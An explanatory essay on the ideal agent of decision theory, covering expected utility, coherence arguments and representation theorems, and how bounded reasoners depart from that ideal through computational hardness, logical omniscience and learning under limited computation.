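# Ideal models of rational choice and the imperfect agents they are used to describe

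## The ideal agent and why it is given perfect computation and constant values

Decision theory studies how an agent should choose among options when it does not know what their outcomes will be, and how its choices relate to its beliefs and desires. An agent is anything that can deliberate and act, usually one person. Philosophers, economists, psychologists and statisticians all use the theory, and most of them start with the same imaginary agent, whose beliefs are consistent, whose values stay fixed and who never makes a mistake in calculation.

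No real person computes perfectly or has constant values. People forget, miscalculate and order different dishes from the same menu. Researchers still use the ideal agent both to explain and to judge what people do, so they have to decide what in an inconsistent person, if anything, corresponds to the model's "beliefs" and "preferences". They disagree about this, and their disagreement is hard to follow without knowing what the ideal agent is for and why theorists gave it perfect computation and constant values.

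### Credence, utility and coherence

The ideal agent has a credence in every proposition, which is a degree of belief from 0 (certainly false) to 1 (certainly true). It also has a utility for every outcome, which is a number for how much it values that outcome. An example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* shows how the two combine. A walker whose credence in rain is 0.6 is deciding whether to take an umbrella. She assigns a utility of 5 to staying dry with the nuisance of an umbrella, 0 to getting soaked, and 10 to staying dry with her hands free.

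| | Rain (0.6) | No rain (0.4) | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Take umbrella | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Leave umbrella | 0 | 10 | 4 |

The last column holds the expected utility of each act: the average utility of its outcomes, each weighted by its probability. If act A leads to outcome O₁ in state of the world S₁, to O₂ in S₂ and so on, then

EU(A) = p(S₁)·u(O₁) + p(S₂)·u(O₂) + … + p(Sₘ)·u(Oₘ)

The expected utility of leaving the umbrella is 0.6 × 0 + 0.4 × 10 = 4. The ideal agent chooses the act with the highest expected utility, so it takes the umbrella.

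The sizes of the utilities matter here as well as their order. If the encumbered walk is given a 4, the soaking a 2 and the free, dry walk an 8, the ranking of the three outcomes stays the same, but taking the umbrella now scores 4 and leaving it scores 4.4, so leaving it becomes the better choice. A utility scale therefore has to record how far apart outcomes are, though its zero and unit are arbitrary, much as they are for temperature. Theorists measure these distances with gambles. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015), a traveller likes Cardiff best, then Bangkok, then Amsterdam. If she is indifferent between Bangkok for certain and a lottery with a 3/4 chance of Cardiff and a 1/4 chance of Amsterdam, then Bangkok has a utility of 0.75 on a scale with Amsterdam at 0 and Cardiff at 1.

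When evidence comes in, the ideal agent revises its credences by Bayes' rule. Its new credence in a hypothesis H, after learning E, is

p(H given E) = p(E given H) × p(H) / p(E)

Suppose the walker sees a clear sky and knows that 20% of rainy days and 70% of dry days begin with one. Her old credences give a clear sky a probability of 0.6 × 0.2 + 0.4 × 0.7 = 0.40, so her new credence in rain is 0.12 / 0.40 = 0.3. Leaving the umbrella now has an expected utility of 7, so she leaves it at home.

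Credences are coherent when they obey the axioms of probability, which require, for example, that the credences in rain and in no rain add up to 1. The classic argument for coherence uses a Dutch book, a set of bets that an incoherent agent will accept one by one and that together guarantee a loss. Someone with a credence of 0.6 in rain and 0.6 in no rain will pay 60p for a ticket that returns £1 if it rains, and another 60p for a ticket that returns £1 if it does not. She spends £1.20 and gets back £1 whether or not it rains.

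Preferences rank one option above another, and they are coherent when they satisfy the axioms of rational choice. The best-known axiom is transitivity, which requires an agent who prefers C to B and B to A to prefer C to A. An agent who instead prefers A to C will swap A for B, swap B for C, and then pay a little to get A back. Philosophers call such an agent a money pump because she ends up with the option she started with and less money.

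Coherence requires only that an agent's preferences fit together, whatever their content. Buchak's *Decision Theory* connects this with David Hume's view that it is not contrary to reason to prefer the destruction of the whole world to a scratched finger. An agent with that preference can pass every test above.

### What a representation theorem proves

Few people could report their utilities to one decimal place. Representation theorems start from preferences alone, so the theory can also apply to people who couldn't.

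In 1944, the mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern published the most famous set of axioms for rational preference. The four axioms apply to preferences over lotteries with known probabilities. Completeness requires that, of any two options, the agent prefers one or is indifferent between them. Transitivity requires that an agent who ranks A at least as high as B, and B at least as high as C, also ranks A at least as high as C. Continuity requires that when B ranks between A and C, some gamble between A and C is as good as B. Independence requires that mixing the same third option into two others, with the same probability, doesn't change the agent's preference between them. Von Neumann and Morgenstern proved that an agent's preferences satisfy these axioms if and only if there is a utility function such that the agent always prefers the lottery with the higher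 expected utility.

In 1954 the statistician Leonard Savage went further by not taking probabilities as given. In his typical example, a cook has to decide whether to break a sixth egg, which may be rotten, into an omelette. From preferences over such acts and a longer list of axioms, Savage derived both a utility function and credences. The philosopher Frank Ramsey had sketched the idea behind this derivation in 1926. If someone is indifferent between winning a prize when a coin lands heads and winning the same prize when it lands tails, and does not care for its own sake which side comes up, her credence in heads must be 0.5.

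The theorems show only that an agent who satisfies the axioms *can be described* as maximising expected utility. They do not establish whether she calculates expected utilities, and other descriptions may fit the same preferences.

### A rule about menus

Another condition on preferences will be important later. Aronowitz, in *The Parts of an Imperfect Agent*, illustrates it with a restaurant. You think the menu has two dishes, Xi'an noodles and aubergine, and you lean slightly towards the aubergine. Then you notice a third dish, Lanzhou noodles, which you have always thought less tasty than Xi'an noodles, so you won't order it. Yet with all three in view, you start to lean towards the Xi'an noodles.

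The drift appears to break the independence of irrelevant alternatives (IIA), the condition that an agent who prefers A to B when only those two are available does not prefer B to A in any larger set that contains both. The name comes from voting theory, where it refers to a somewhat different condition. An agent satisfies IIA automatically if it gives each dish a fixed value and always orders the available dish with the highest value. Suppose it values aubergine at 6, Xi'an noodles at 5 and Lanzhou noodles at 3. It prefers aubergine to Xi'an noodles whether or not Lanzhou noodles are on the menu, because adding them doesn't change the other two values.

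Aronowitz defines IIA as a constraint on preferences, not on orders. A diner whose orders sometimes fail to reflect her preferences could switch dishes without violating IIA, so the switch is evidence of a violation but not proof.

### Three uses of one model

Theorists use this model in three ways, and a reason that justifies an assumption in one use may not justify it in another.

One use of the theory is to set out how people ought to choose. In *Decision Theory*, Thoma distinguishes between using it as advice to follow step by step and using it as a standard for judging whether someone else acted rationally. If most people are bad at calculating expected utilities, they may do better with rules of thumb, in which case expected utility is bad advice but still a sound standard.

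Economists and psychologists also use the model to predict behaviour. They assume that people maximise expected utility, fill in plausible numbers, and work out, for example, how much insurance people will buy. Using the same model to advise and to predict is peculiar to the human sciences. *Rationality, Preferences, and Utility Theory* notes that "Chemists offer no advice to benzine molecules". The two uses are also easy to confuse. Blume and Easley (2007), in *Rationality*, complain that economics textbooks defend transitivity with the money pump and then move on to a theory of what consumers buy. But the money pump shows at most that intransitive preferences are a bad idea, not that shoppers lack them. Jessica Hullman (2025), in *Separating the whack from the chaff in critiques of decision theory*, makes the opposite complaint, about critics who argue that the theory fails as a standard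 because people are not rational.

The remaining use is interpretation, which means working out what someone believes and wants from what she does. Ramsey's coin is an early case, and the philosophers Donald Davidson and David Lewis later made the assumption of rationality central to understanding other people at all. Buchak gives the example of a woman who generally gets up at seven to run but occasionally sleeps through the alarm. We still say that she prefers to exercise in the morning. Buchak proposes that the interpreter look for the coherent set of preferences closest to the agent's actual ones and infer her beliefs and desires from that set. The interpreter therefore assumes that the agent is roughly rational, whereas someone who applies the theory as a standard asks whether she is rational throughout.

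When people systematically depart from expected utility theory, psychologists trying to predict their choices tend to change the theory. Buchak observes that interpreters instead keep the theory and reconsider how those people see their options.

### Why the ideal agent never miscalculates

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bounded Rationality* describes the perfectly rational agent of economics as knowing all its options, foreseeing their consequences and being able to find the best one, however complex the problem. Extreme as this description seems, most of it follows from the axioms of rational choice.

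Completeness applies to every pair of options, and in Savage's system the options include every possible way of assigning outcomes to states. The umbrella problem has two states and three outcomes, which makes 3² = 9 acts. The walker can perform only two of them, but she must have preferences about the other seven too, including one that leaves her soaked whether or not it rains. With twenty states and ten outcomes, there are 10²⁰ acts. Any real decision would need far more than twenty states, because Savage wanted the description of each state to include everything that might be relevant to the agent.

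The axioms of probability are just as demanding. They assign probability 1 to every logical truth, so a coherent agent is certain of all of them, including those nobody has proved. Savage noted that a person who has to bet on a remote digit of π must compute the digit to comply fully with the theory, even if the computing costs more than the prize. He suspected that no one could build the cost of thinking into the theory without paradox, but could not show it.

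An agent that runs out of time or memory will break some axiom, and the theorem will no longer apply to it. In this sense, theorists committed themselves to perfect computation when they chose axioms that hold without exception, because only an agent with no limits can satisfy them.

That explains how the assumption came to be adopted, but it does not yet justify keeping it. Herbert Simon, the economist and psychologist who coined the term "bounded rationality", thought nothing could justify it for real creatures. Hertwig and Kozyreva recall his remark that rational choice theory deserved a home in Platonic heaven and had no place in the real world.

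Hullman defends the ideal agent as an upper limit on performance. Real people have incomplete information, ill-defined preferences and finite capacity, but an analyst seldom knows the extent of these limits. She therefore models an agent without them, which she does understand, and measures how far real people fall short of it. If the walker doesn't look at the sky, the best she can do is take the umbrella, for an expected utility of 5. If she looks, then with probability 0.4 she sees a clear sky and leaves the umbrella, for 7. With probability 0.6 the sky is not clear, her credence in rain rises to 0.8, and she takes the umbrella, for 5. Looking first is worth 0.4 × 7 + 0.6 × 5 = 5.8, and no one with the same information can beat that on average. A real walker who looks every morning and averages 5.2 gets a quarter of the 0.8 that looking can add, and an analyst can establish this without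 any theory of how the walker thinks.

This is a good argument for using the ideal to measure how well people choose. It doesn't support using the ideal to predict their choices, since people may not choose as well as possible, and it gives only qualified support to using the ideal as advice. The philosopher James Joyce, as Thoma reports, holds that people may work with a simplified version of their problem as long as they have reason to think the full version would give the same answer. Thoma suggests that if deliberation takes a lot of time or effort, it may be sensible to settle for the simplified problem even when one expects the full one to give a slightly different answer.

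For those who want to predict or interpret choices, another reason matters more. A model without errors is far easier to identify from data, meaning that observations narrow down what the agent's credences and utilities could be. In Ramsey's coin example, if a bettor who never errs takes the offer that pays on heads, that one choice shows that her credence in heads is at least 0.5. If she errs some unknown share of the time, one choice shows very little, and even after a hundred choices the analyst still has to separate how she leans from how often she errs. Blume and Easley add that psychologically richer theories may be too complicated to put into a model of a whole market and may require data that researchers can collect only in a laboratory.

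These are real advantages for the analyst, but the fact that a model is easy to fit is not evidence that people resemble it. Blume and Easley concede that if people make consistent errors in some class of choices, then conclusions about their welfare drawn from those choices are "at best misleading".

### Why its values hold still

Stigler and Becker (1977) make a well-known case for constant values in *De Gustibus Non Est Disputandum*. The title is an old saying that there is no arguing about tastes. Stigler and Becker take it to mean that people don't argue about tastes for the same reason they don't argue about the Rocky Mountains, which is that both stay the same from year to year and are the same for everyone.

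Stigler and Becker objected to explaining changes in behavior by changes in taste. An economist notices that people have started to buy more of something, finds no obvious cause, concludes that tastes have changed, and looks no further. The economist could have said the same whatever people had done, because a change of taste can account for a rise, a fall or no movement at all. Unstable tastes, they wrote, offer "endless degrees of freedom" and serve as a "convenient crutch" when the analysis has bogged down. Explanations based on prices and incomes are easier to test. If the price of something goes up, the theory implies that people will generally buy less of it, and the data can show otherwise.

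Stigler and Becker therefore set out to explain apparent changes of taste without assuming that tastes change. The economist Alfred Marshall had observed that the more good music people hear, the more they want. Stigler and Becker supposed that a listener values music *appreciation*, which she produces from her time and skill, and that her skill grows with listening. Suppose an hour of her time is worth £20. As a novice she gets one unit of appreciation from an hour, so each unit costs £20. With practice she gets two, at £10 each. She consumes more because the price has halved, while her utility function has stayed the same. They treated heroin as the reverse case, in which past use makes each unit of euphoria more expensive. A user who is reluctant to give up euphoria as its price rises will need more and more of the drug. They concluded that taxes or police action that raise the price of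 the drug should have relatively little effect on how much addicts use.

Stigler and Becker acknowledged that their argument cannot be proved directly, and they asked readers to judge it by its results. A sceptic can reply that nobody observes a listener's stock of musical skill, so economists keep some of the freedom to fit their explanations to behaviour that they had when they could appeal to changing tastes. Stigler and Becker also claimed that tastes are both stable over time and similar between people, which is a much stronger claim than the complaint about lazy explanation supports. *De Gustibus Non Est Disputandum: An Experimental Investigation* (2014), an experiment built on their framework, used a randomised intervention to change participants' opportunities and measured their attitudes to risk, competitiveness and confidence. It found considerable differences in preferences between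 people.

A second argument for constant values does not depend on economics. Most axioms of choice relate several choices to one another, so they apply only if the same set of preferences lies behind all of them. The French economist Maurice Allais devised a pair of choices in the 1950s that illustrates this. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's version, someone draws one of a hundred numbered tickets.

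| | Ticket 1 | Tickets 2–34 | Tickets 35–100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choice 1, gamble | $0 | $2,500 | $2,400 |
| Choice 1, safe | $2,400 | $2,400 | $2,400 |
| Choice 2, gamble | $0 | $2,500 | $0 |
| Choice 2, safer | $2,400 | $2,400 | $0 |

Many people take the safe option in choice 1 and the gamble in choice 2. In each choice the last column is the same for both options, so it drops out of the comparison. For an expected utility maximiser, playing safe in choice 1 then means that

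0.34·u($2,400) > 0.01·u($0) + 0.33·u($2,500)

and gambling in choice 2 means exactly the reverse. No utility function can satisfy both. But the contradiction depends on the letter u standing for the same function each time. Let the agent's values shift between the two choices and it vanishes, along with any ground for calling her incoherent.

The money pump also shows inconsistency only if values stay constant, since its victim may have changed her mind before each trade and got what she wanted every time. Likewise, the diner's two leanings conflict only if the arrival of the Lanzhou noodles left the diner's values unchanged. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on bounded rationality challenges much of the experimental evidence for intransitive preferences on the same grounds, because clashing preferences at different moments do not show that a person held inconsistent preferences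 at any one moment.

Theorists can also explain away apparent violations by redescribing the options. Blume and Easley imagine a hungry but well-mannered dinner guest who never takes the largest piece. Offered a small, a medium and a large piece, he takes the medium one. If the large piece has already gone, he takes the small one. His choices violate IIA, though nobody would think him irrational. "The medium piece" and "the medium piece when it is the largest left" may be different options to him, in which case there is no violation. But if theorists may split options that finely whenever they like, no choices will ever count as a violation, and, as Buchak points out, we can no longer tell someone who has made a mistake from someone with a different aim. Philosophers have therefore proposed limits on redescription. John Broome would count two outcomes as different only if it is rational to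 prefer one to the other, and Philip Pettit only if they differ in some quality that the agent cares about.

The argument from the axioms requires utilities to stay constant only while someone makes the choices being compared, which in Allais's case takes a few minutes. Stigler and Becker wanted them to stay constant for decades and across whole populations. A theorist can insist on short-term constancy as a condition for calling any two choices inconsistent and still believe that people value different things at sixty than at twenty.

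## Where real reasoners and learners depart from the ideal

### How many credences an ideal agent needs

The walker with the umbrella was unsure only about rain, so a single number, her credence in rain, described her whole state of opinion. If she also wonders whether it will be windy, there are four possible days (wet and windy, wet and still, dry and windy, dry and still), and she needs a credence in each. The four credences must add up to 1, so any three determine the fourth. With n yes-or-no propositions there are 2ⁿ combinations, so a full set of credences takes 2ⁿ − 1 numbers.

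| Propositions | Numbers needed |
|---|---|
| 2 | 3 |
| 5 | 31 |
| 10 | 1,023 |
| 30 | 1,073,741,823 |
| 300 | about 2 × 10⁹⁰ |

Pollock (2007) notes in *Probable Probabilities* that the last figure in the table is already far larger than the number of elementary particles in the universe, which recent estimates put at 10⁸⁰ to 10⁸⁵. Many real problems involve more than three hundred propositions.

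Knowing how likely each of two propositions is on its own doesn't help much in working out how likely both are to be true. If someone has a credence of 0.7 in one and 0.6 in the other, the axioms of probability allow her any credence from 0.3 to 0.6 in both being true.

In *Change in View* (1986), the philosopher Gilbert Harman argued that updating by Bayes' rule requires far too many credences for a human mind. To revise her credence in a hypothesis H when she learns evidence E, an agent needs a credence in H and E together. If she wants to be ready for any of ten pieces of evidence to turn out true or false, she faces 2¹⁰ = 1,024 combinations, and she needs a credence in each of them joined to every proposition she might want to revise. Harman concluded that people do not reason by adjusting credences. On his view, as far as reasoning is concerned, they either have a belief stored in memory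 or they don't, and their degrees of confidence are only implicit, perhaps in how much else they would have to change to give up a belief.

Staffel (2013), in *Can there be reasoning with degrees of belief?*, argues that this last suggestion gets confidence wrong. Suppose you have drawn twenty marbles from a large jar and nineteen were black, so your credence that a later marble will be black is 0.95. From another jar you have drawn a million marbles, of which 900,000 were black, so your credence is 0.9. You then draw twenty red marbles in a row from each jar. The share of black marbles drawn falls from 95% to under 48% for the first jar but barely changes for the second. Your opinion about the first jar was therefore much easier to overturn, even though you were more confident in it.

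Staffel also denies that people need to store their credences in advance. For example, a fan watching a Formula 1 race is 80% confident that Jenson Button will finish second. Then she hears his team tell him to slow down because he is short of fuel, and her credence drops to 5%. She had never considered how likely he was to finish second if he ran short of fuel in the 34th lap, so she worked it out on the spot from what she knew about racing.

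People seem able to answer a great many questions about probability. Icard, in *Subjective Probability as Sampling Propensity*, uses the example of guessing what is in a room. Most people would say that an unknown room is more likely to contain a chair than a stove, but would say the opposite if told that it has a sink. With only five objects, there are 32 possible rooms and 80 conditional probabilities that someone could ask about. With forty objects, there are over a trillion possible rooms.

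If people work out these answers when they need them, they must work from something smaller than the full table. Millgram (1991), in *Harman's Hardness Arguments*, suggests they could use a Bayesian network, a diagram with a point for each proposition and arrows from each proposition to those that depend on it directly. The agent stores only how likely each proposition is for each combination of truth values of the propositions that point to it. If there are thirty propositions and none has more than two arrows coming in, each needs at most 2² = 4 numbers, so the network needs at most 120 instead of about a billion.

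The diagram saves work by leaving out links between beliefs that don't bear directly on each other. Millgram's beliefs about the corner grocery bear on his beliefs about East Asian politics only because he buys his newspaper there, and the grocer might conceivably be selling forged copies of *The New York Times*. Once he has settled how likely his copy is to be genuine, he can ignore the grocery when he thinks about East Asian politics. Harman's numbers would apply to a mind in which every belief bore directly on every other, but few people's beliefs are like that.

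Pollock doubts that networks are a complete solution. He imagines a table with 300 numbered blocks and a button for each. Pressing a button costs $2 and sends a robot arm to remove that block, and you earn $100 if the arm succeeds. Half of the blocks are greasy. The arm always removes a clean block, but it removes a greasy one only one time in ten. You have 300 chances to press a button, and between presses you may pay $1 to look at the table. A complete description needs a probability for each block and each set of blocks that might still be on the table, which comes to more than 2³⁰⁰ numbers. When Pollock surveyed the automated planners of the time, most could not represent the problem, but most people he asked quickly gave the best plan, which is to press every button once and never look.

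A short calculation supports that plan. A first press removes a block with probability 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.55, so it is worth $55 less the $2 cost. A second press on the same button removes a block only if the first one failed, and is worth $4.50 less $2. People who find the plan assume that the blocks don't affect one another, so they never need the huge table. Pollock argues that it is reasonable to assume this kind of independence until something counts against it. But the assumption doesn't follow from the axioms of probability, so people who rely on it are using a rule of reasoning that goes beyond coherence.

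### When calculation is the obstacle

A Bayesian network reduces how much an agent has to remember, but the agent may still have too much to calculate. In 1990 Gregory Cooper proved that exact inference, which means calculating the precise probability of a proposition from the network and some evidence, is NP-hard.

NP is the class of yes-or-no problems for which every yes answer has a proof that a computer can check quickly. "Quickly" means that the number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size n, such as n² or n³. A method whose steps double with each added item soon becomes impractical. A problem is NP-hard if a quick method for solving it would yield a quick method for every problem in NP.

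Cooper's proof used a logic puzzle called 3-SAT, in which the solver is given clauses such as "A or B or not C" and has to decide whether some way of making the letters true or false satisfies them all. The proof turned each puzzle into a network by using a fair coin flip to make each letter true or false, then adding a proposition for each clause and a final proposition that every clause holds. The probability of the final proposition is the share of settings that solve the puzzle, so it is zero exactly when there are no solutions. Anyone who could quickly calculate probabilities in every network could therefore quickly solve every 3-SAT puzzle. She could also quickly solve every problem in NP, because any such problem can be quickly rewritten as a 3-SAT puzzle.

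Estimating probabilities is NP-hard in general even if people need only a rough answer, as Paul Dagum and Michael Luby proved in 1993. Someone who answers "0.5" to every question about probability is never wrong by more than 0.5. A method that guaranteed any fixed improvement on that, for every network and every body of evidence, could be used to solve all the problems in NP.

Both results concern worst cases. They rule out a quick method that works on every network (if P and NP differ), but many particular networks are easy. Millgram notes that in a tree-shaped network, the time needed to take in new evidence grows only with the length of the longest path. He adds that AI researchers expect almost any interesting problem to be intractable in the general case, but solve such problems anyway by making assumptions about the cases they are likely to meet. To show that people can't reason with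 credences, Harman would need evidence that their beliefs form the difficult kind of network.

The results also matter only if P, the class of yes-or-no problems that a computer can solve quickly, is different from NP. Most computer scientists believe it is, but the question is open. If the two classes were the same, a quick method, in the mathematical sense of "quick", could find a good approximation in every network. Exact inference might still be hard, because it can require counting all the solutions to a puzzle, not just deciding whether there are any.

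Some researchers relied on a stronger assumption, the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which holds that the time needed to solve 3-SAT grows exponentially with the number of variables. In 2010 Johan Kwisthout, Hans Bodlaender and Linda van der Gaag used it to argue that no method could quickly handle arbitrary Bayesian networks unless their connections were close to tree-like, within a measurable limit. In October 2026 an OpenAI model refuted the hypothesis. OpenAI checked the proof a day later in Lean, a language for computer-verified proofs, according to Enter.co's *OpenAI dice que su IA refutó la Hipótesis del Tiempo Exponencial*. Other researchers posted simpler proofs within days, as Lance Fortnow reported in *The Exponential Time Refutation* on the blog Computational Complexity (2026). Bounds that assumed the hypothesis have therefore lost that support, although some of them may still be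 true for other reasons.

The refutation doesn't affect Cooper's result or Dagum and Luby's, because neither assumed the hypothesis. It also makes little practical difference. According to Aaronson (2026), the new method solves 3-SAT in time that grows roughly as exp(n/√log n). For a million letters, ignoring constant factors, that reduces the exponent from 1,000,000 to about 270,000.

A simpler way of reasoning may be no easier to carry out. Philosophers often suggest that people save effort by treating very likely propositions as settled, but Kinney reports in *How (Relational) Beliefs Simplify Reasoning* that a model of such reasoning, which Staffel examined in 2019, is just as intractable as exact Bayesian updating. Millgram makes a similar complaint about Harman's alternative, in which people revise their all-or-nothing beliefs by asking whether a change would make those beliefs support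 one another better. To measure that support, a person would probably have to trace every path by which one belief supports another. This task resembles the network reliability problem in engineering, which is at least as hard as any problem in NP. Sampling from a model is an alternative to calculating with it, but Icard concedes that for many models even sampling can't give nearly perfect answers in a reasonable time.

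### Logical omniscience

Philosophers call an agent logically omniscient if it is certain of every logical truth, as the axioms of probability require. *A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality* (Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer, 2023) gives definite payoffs to Savage's bet on a remote digit of π. One option pays the 10¹⁰⁰th binary digit of π, which is either 0 or 1, and the other pays 0.6 for certain. The ideal agent knows the digit, so it takes the bet if the digit is 1 and the sure payment if it is 0. A person who consults the theory learns only that she should compute the digit, which she probably can't do. Most people would say she should take the 0.6, since nothing she can work out favours either value, so the bet seems to be worth 0.5.

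A sensible person leaves most of the consequences of her beliefs undrawn, because there is a limit to what she can believe explicitly. Harman (1984) observes that anyone who can add already believes, in a sense, that 10,001 + 1 = 10,002, that 10,002 + 1 = 10,003, and so on without end. Storing these trivial sums would leave less room for anything useful.

In 1967, in the same journal issue as Savage's remarks on π, the philosopher Ian Hacking proposed relaxing the ideal by replacing logical possibility with personal possibility, where a proposition is possible for a person if she does not know it to be false. Her credences have to agree with what she knows, but she does not know everything that follows from it. She may know p and know that p implies q, yet not know q because she has never put the two together. On this view, she may have a credence of 0.5 that the digit of π is 1 until she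 works it out. A bookmaker who knew the digit could sell her a bet that was bound to lose, but she would have no way of seeing that.

The statistician I. J. Good described how such credences change as a person thinks. Suppose someone asks you whether 1,001 is prime. About 15% of the numbers in that region are. You notice that it is odd, which doubles the chance to about 30%. It is not divisible by 3, which raises the chance to 45%, or by 5, which raises it to about 56%. Then you try 7, find that 7 × 143 = 1,001, and your credence drops to zero. You have observed nothing new about the world since hearing the question. Good called these probabilities dynamic and thought chess players rely on them when they judge a position before analysing it further. As Icard recounts, Good did not expect anyone's first hunches to satisfy the axioms. He thought people arrive at consistent probabilities by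 checking their hunches against the theory.

Hacking and Good allow credences between 0 and 1 in mathematical facts. But if any such credence is acceptable until the calculation is finished, a person who is 90% confident that the remote digit is 1 has done nothing wrong, and she will turn down the sure 0.6. An account of these credences therefore has to explain why 0.5 is more sensible than 0.9.

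Philosophers disagree about how serious this problem is, partly because they use the theory for different things. Daniel Garber contrasts a Bayesian who acts as the "thought police", clubbing people into line when they break the rules, with one who describes an ideal learning machine. It would be unreasonable for the police to punish people for not knowing the digits of π, but someone describing an ideal machine may give it any knowledge she likes. She will then have trouble using it to explain how a limited machine, or a person, learns mathematics.

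### Learning to bet on what you can't compute

Oesterheld and colleagues look for guidance in repetition. Their agent faces an endless series of decisions. Each time, it chooses an option, estimates the reward it will get on a scale from 0 to 1, and then sees the reward. It also has a stock of hypotheses, which are simple programs that recommend an option and promise a reward. The agent counts as rational if it meets two conditions in the long run:

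- Its estimates are not, on average, higher than the rewards it gets.
- If a hypothesis keeps promising more than the agent's own estimate, the agent must keep testing it by following its advice. It may go on rejecting the hypothesis only if the rewards in those tests fall short of the promises by a total that grows without limit.

The case of π illustrates these conditions. In each round the agent chooses between a varying sure payment and the value of a binary digit of π, with later digits in later rounds. One hypothesis always recommends the sure payment and promises exactly that amount. Because the payment always matches the promise, the agent cannot keep rejecting this hypothesis, and the agent's estimates must eventually be at least as high as the sure payment. Another hypothesis always recommends the digit and promises 0.49. If the agent can't predict the digits, they pay 0.5 on average,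 which is more than promised, so the agent can't keep rejecting this hypothesis either. The same is true for promises of 0.499, 0.4999 and so on.

The agent's estimates must therefore approach at least the higher of 0.5 and the sure payment. Since it may not overestimate, it must actually earn that much. To do so, it must take the digit when the sure payment is below 0.5 and the sure payment when it is above 0.5, in all but a vanishing fraction of rounds. When the sure payment is 0.6, for example, the agent learns to take it without ever having to compute the digit.

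Oesterheld and colleagues prove that an agent with limited computing power can meet these conditions, and they build one using a method that resembles an auction. Every hypothesis has an account and bids the reward it promises, up to its account balance. The agent follows the highest bidder for the round, and that hypothesis then pays its bid and collects the actual reward. A hypothesis that promised 0.9 for betting on π would lose an average of 0.4 each time it won and would soon be unable to bid. Every account also receives small allowances, so no hypothesis is shut out for ever, but the total allowance in each round shrinks towards zero.

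The same approach handles a puzzle that an omniscient agent cannot solve. An agent can take a sure 0.5 or a second option, which pays 1 if the agent's own program would choose the sure 0.5 and 0 otherwise. Suppose the agent always takes the better option and knows in advance what it will do. If it will take the sure 0.5, the second option is worth 1 and is better. If it will take the second option, that option is worth nothing and the sure 0.5 is better. No agent can therefore satisfy the standard theory here. A learner under the new conditions finds that the second option pays nothing whenever it takes it, and settles on the sure 0.5. Something similar happens in games, where each player tries to predict the others.

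The theory constrains the agent only in the long run. The agent must eventually treat remote digits of π as even bets, but it could bet foolishly for its first million rounds and still meet the standard, so the theory gives no guidance on a single bet on π. Oesterheld and colleagues say that it does not determine what odds to accept on Goldbach's conjecture, a claim about prime numbers, and that no theory could determine how an agent should best spend ten hours of computing on an arbitrary problem. The agent also considers only the reward in the current round, ignoring how its choice may affect later rounds, and it needs slightly more computing power than the hypotheses it judges. These limits distinguish the approach from bounded optimality, where the standard is the best program that a given machine could run.

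The conditions also do not make the agent fully coherent. Its estimates are forecasts of reward, not credences in propositions, and Oesterheld and colleagues leave open whether some version of the theory would make them fit together as probabilities do.

### Thinking in small worlds

Human reasoners rarely have a long list of hypotheses to work with. Savage distinguished the "grand world", in which the agent takes everything relevant into account, from the "small worlds" that people use in practice, such as the umbrella problem. People move between many such models, and the axioms of rational choice don't specify when to switch from one to another.

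*The Bounded Bayesian* (Laskey, 1992) analyses an agent that can hold only two models at a time. The agent forecasts with its current model, picks a rival at random, and keeps whichever is more plausible given its initial plausibility and everything seen so far. Suppose the walker's current model gives each day a 60% chance of rain, the rival gives 30%, and it rains on three days out of ten. The probability of a particular sequence with three wet days is 0.6³ × 0.4⁷, or about 0.00035, on the current model and 0.3³ × 0.7⁷, or about 0.0022, on the rival. The evidence favours the rival by about six to one. The walker switches if she initially thought the two models equally plausible, but keeps her own if she thought it ten times as plausible as the rival.

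Laskey notes that such an agent keeps its view through a good deal of contrary evidence and then changes it suddenly, much as Thomas Kuhn said scientists do. She does not present the procedure as a faithful account of human psychology. She proves that if one of a finite set of models is correct, and the agent tries every model infinitely often, its forecasts will come to match those of the correct model and those of an ideal agent that weighs all the models at once.

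The proof requires the agent to remember the entire past so that it can test each new rival model against it. Laskey therefore describes a forgetful version, which compares the models only on what has happened since the rival appeared. This version can fail if the world is changing, because a bad model may do well for a while and replace the correct one. Laskey also notes that real forecasters do not have infinite time.

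Laskey treats the larger model as the calculation the agent would like to do if it could. She does not claim that it records the agent's "true" beliefs, or even that the agent has beliefs about the grand world at all. So two theorists could accept Laskey's mathematics and still disagree about whether the walker has a credence in rain beyond the forecast of whichever model she is using.

### Possibilities nobody has thought of

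Laskey's agent chooses from a fixed set of models. Similarly, the ideal learner starts with every hypothesis, gives each a credence, and then only has to adjust those credences. But people often discover that the true explanation was not among the hypotheses they had considered.

Under Bayes' rule, when you rule out a possibility, your credences in the others rise but keep their proportions. In another of Staffel's examples, four horses are due to race, and your credences in their winning are 0.4 for Aristotle, 0.3 for Bacon, and 0.15 each for Confucius and Descartes. If you learn that Aristotle can't win, your credences in the other three rise to 0.5, 0.25 and 0.25.

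In 2013 the economists Edi Karni and Marie-Louise Vierø proposed that people should do the reverse when they discover a new possibility, scaling down their credences in the old ones while keeping the proportions between them. They called this rule reverse Bayesianism. Suppose you thought that only three horses were running, Bacon, Confucius and Descartes, and gave them credences of 0.5, 0.25 and 0.25. You then discover a fourth horse. If you give it a credence of 0.4, you scale the others down to 0.3, 0.15 and 0.15, so Bacon is still twice as likely to win as Confucius. The rule does not determine how much credence the new horse should get.

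This looks sensible for horses, but philosophers have found cases where it fails. In one by Katie Steele and H. Orri Stefánsson, you see your partner go into your best friend's house on an evening when she said she would be working late. You become convinced that they are having an affair and are not just close friends. Then someone suggests a possibility you hadn't considered, that they are planning a surprise party for your birthday. You now think an affair is much less likely relative to a close friendship, and you seem right to do so. Yet the rule requires you to keep the ratio of the two probabilities the same.

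A defender of the rule could divide the change into two steps. First you become aware of the party and scale your credences down in proportion. Then you notice that a party would explain what you saw, and you revise in the usual way. This saves the rule, but it is hard to say what your credences were after you thought of the party but before you saw why it mattered.

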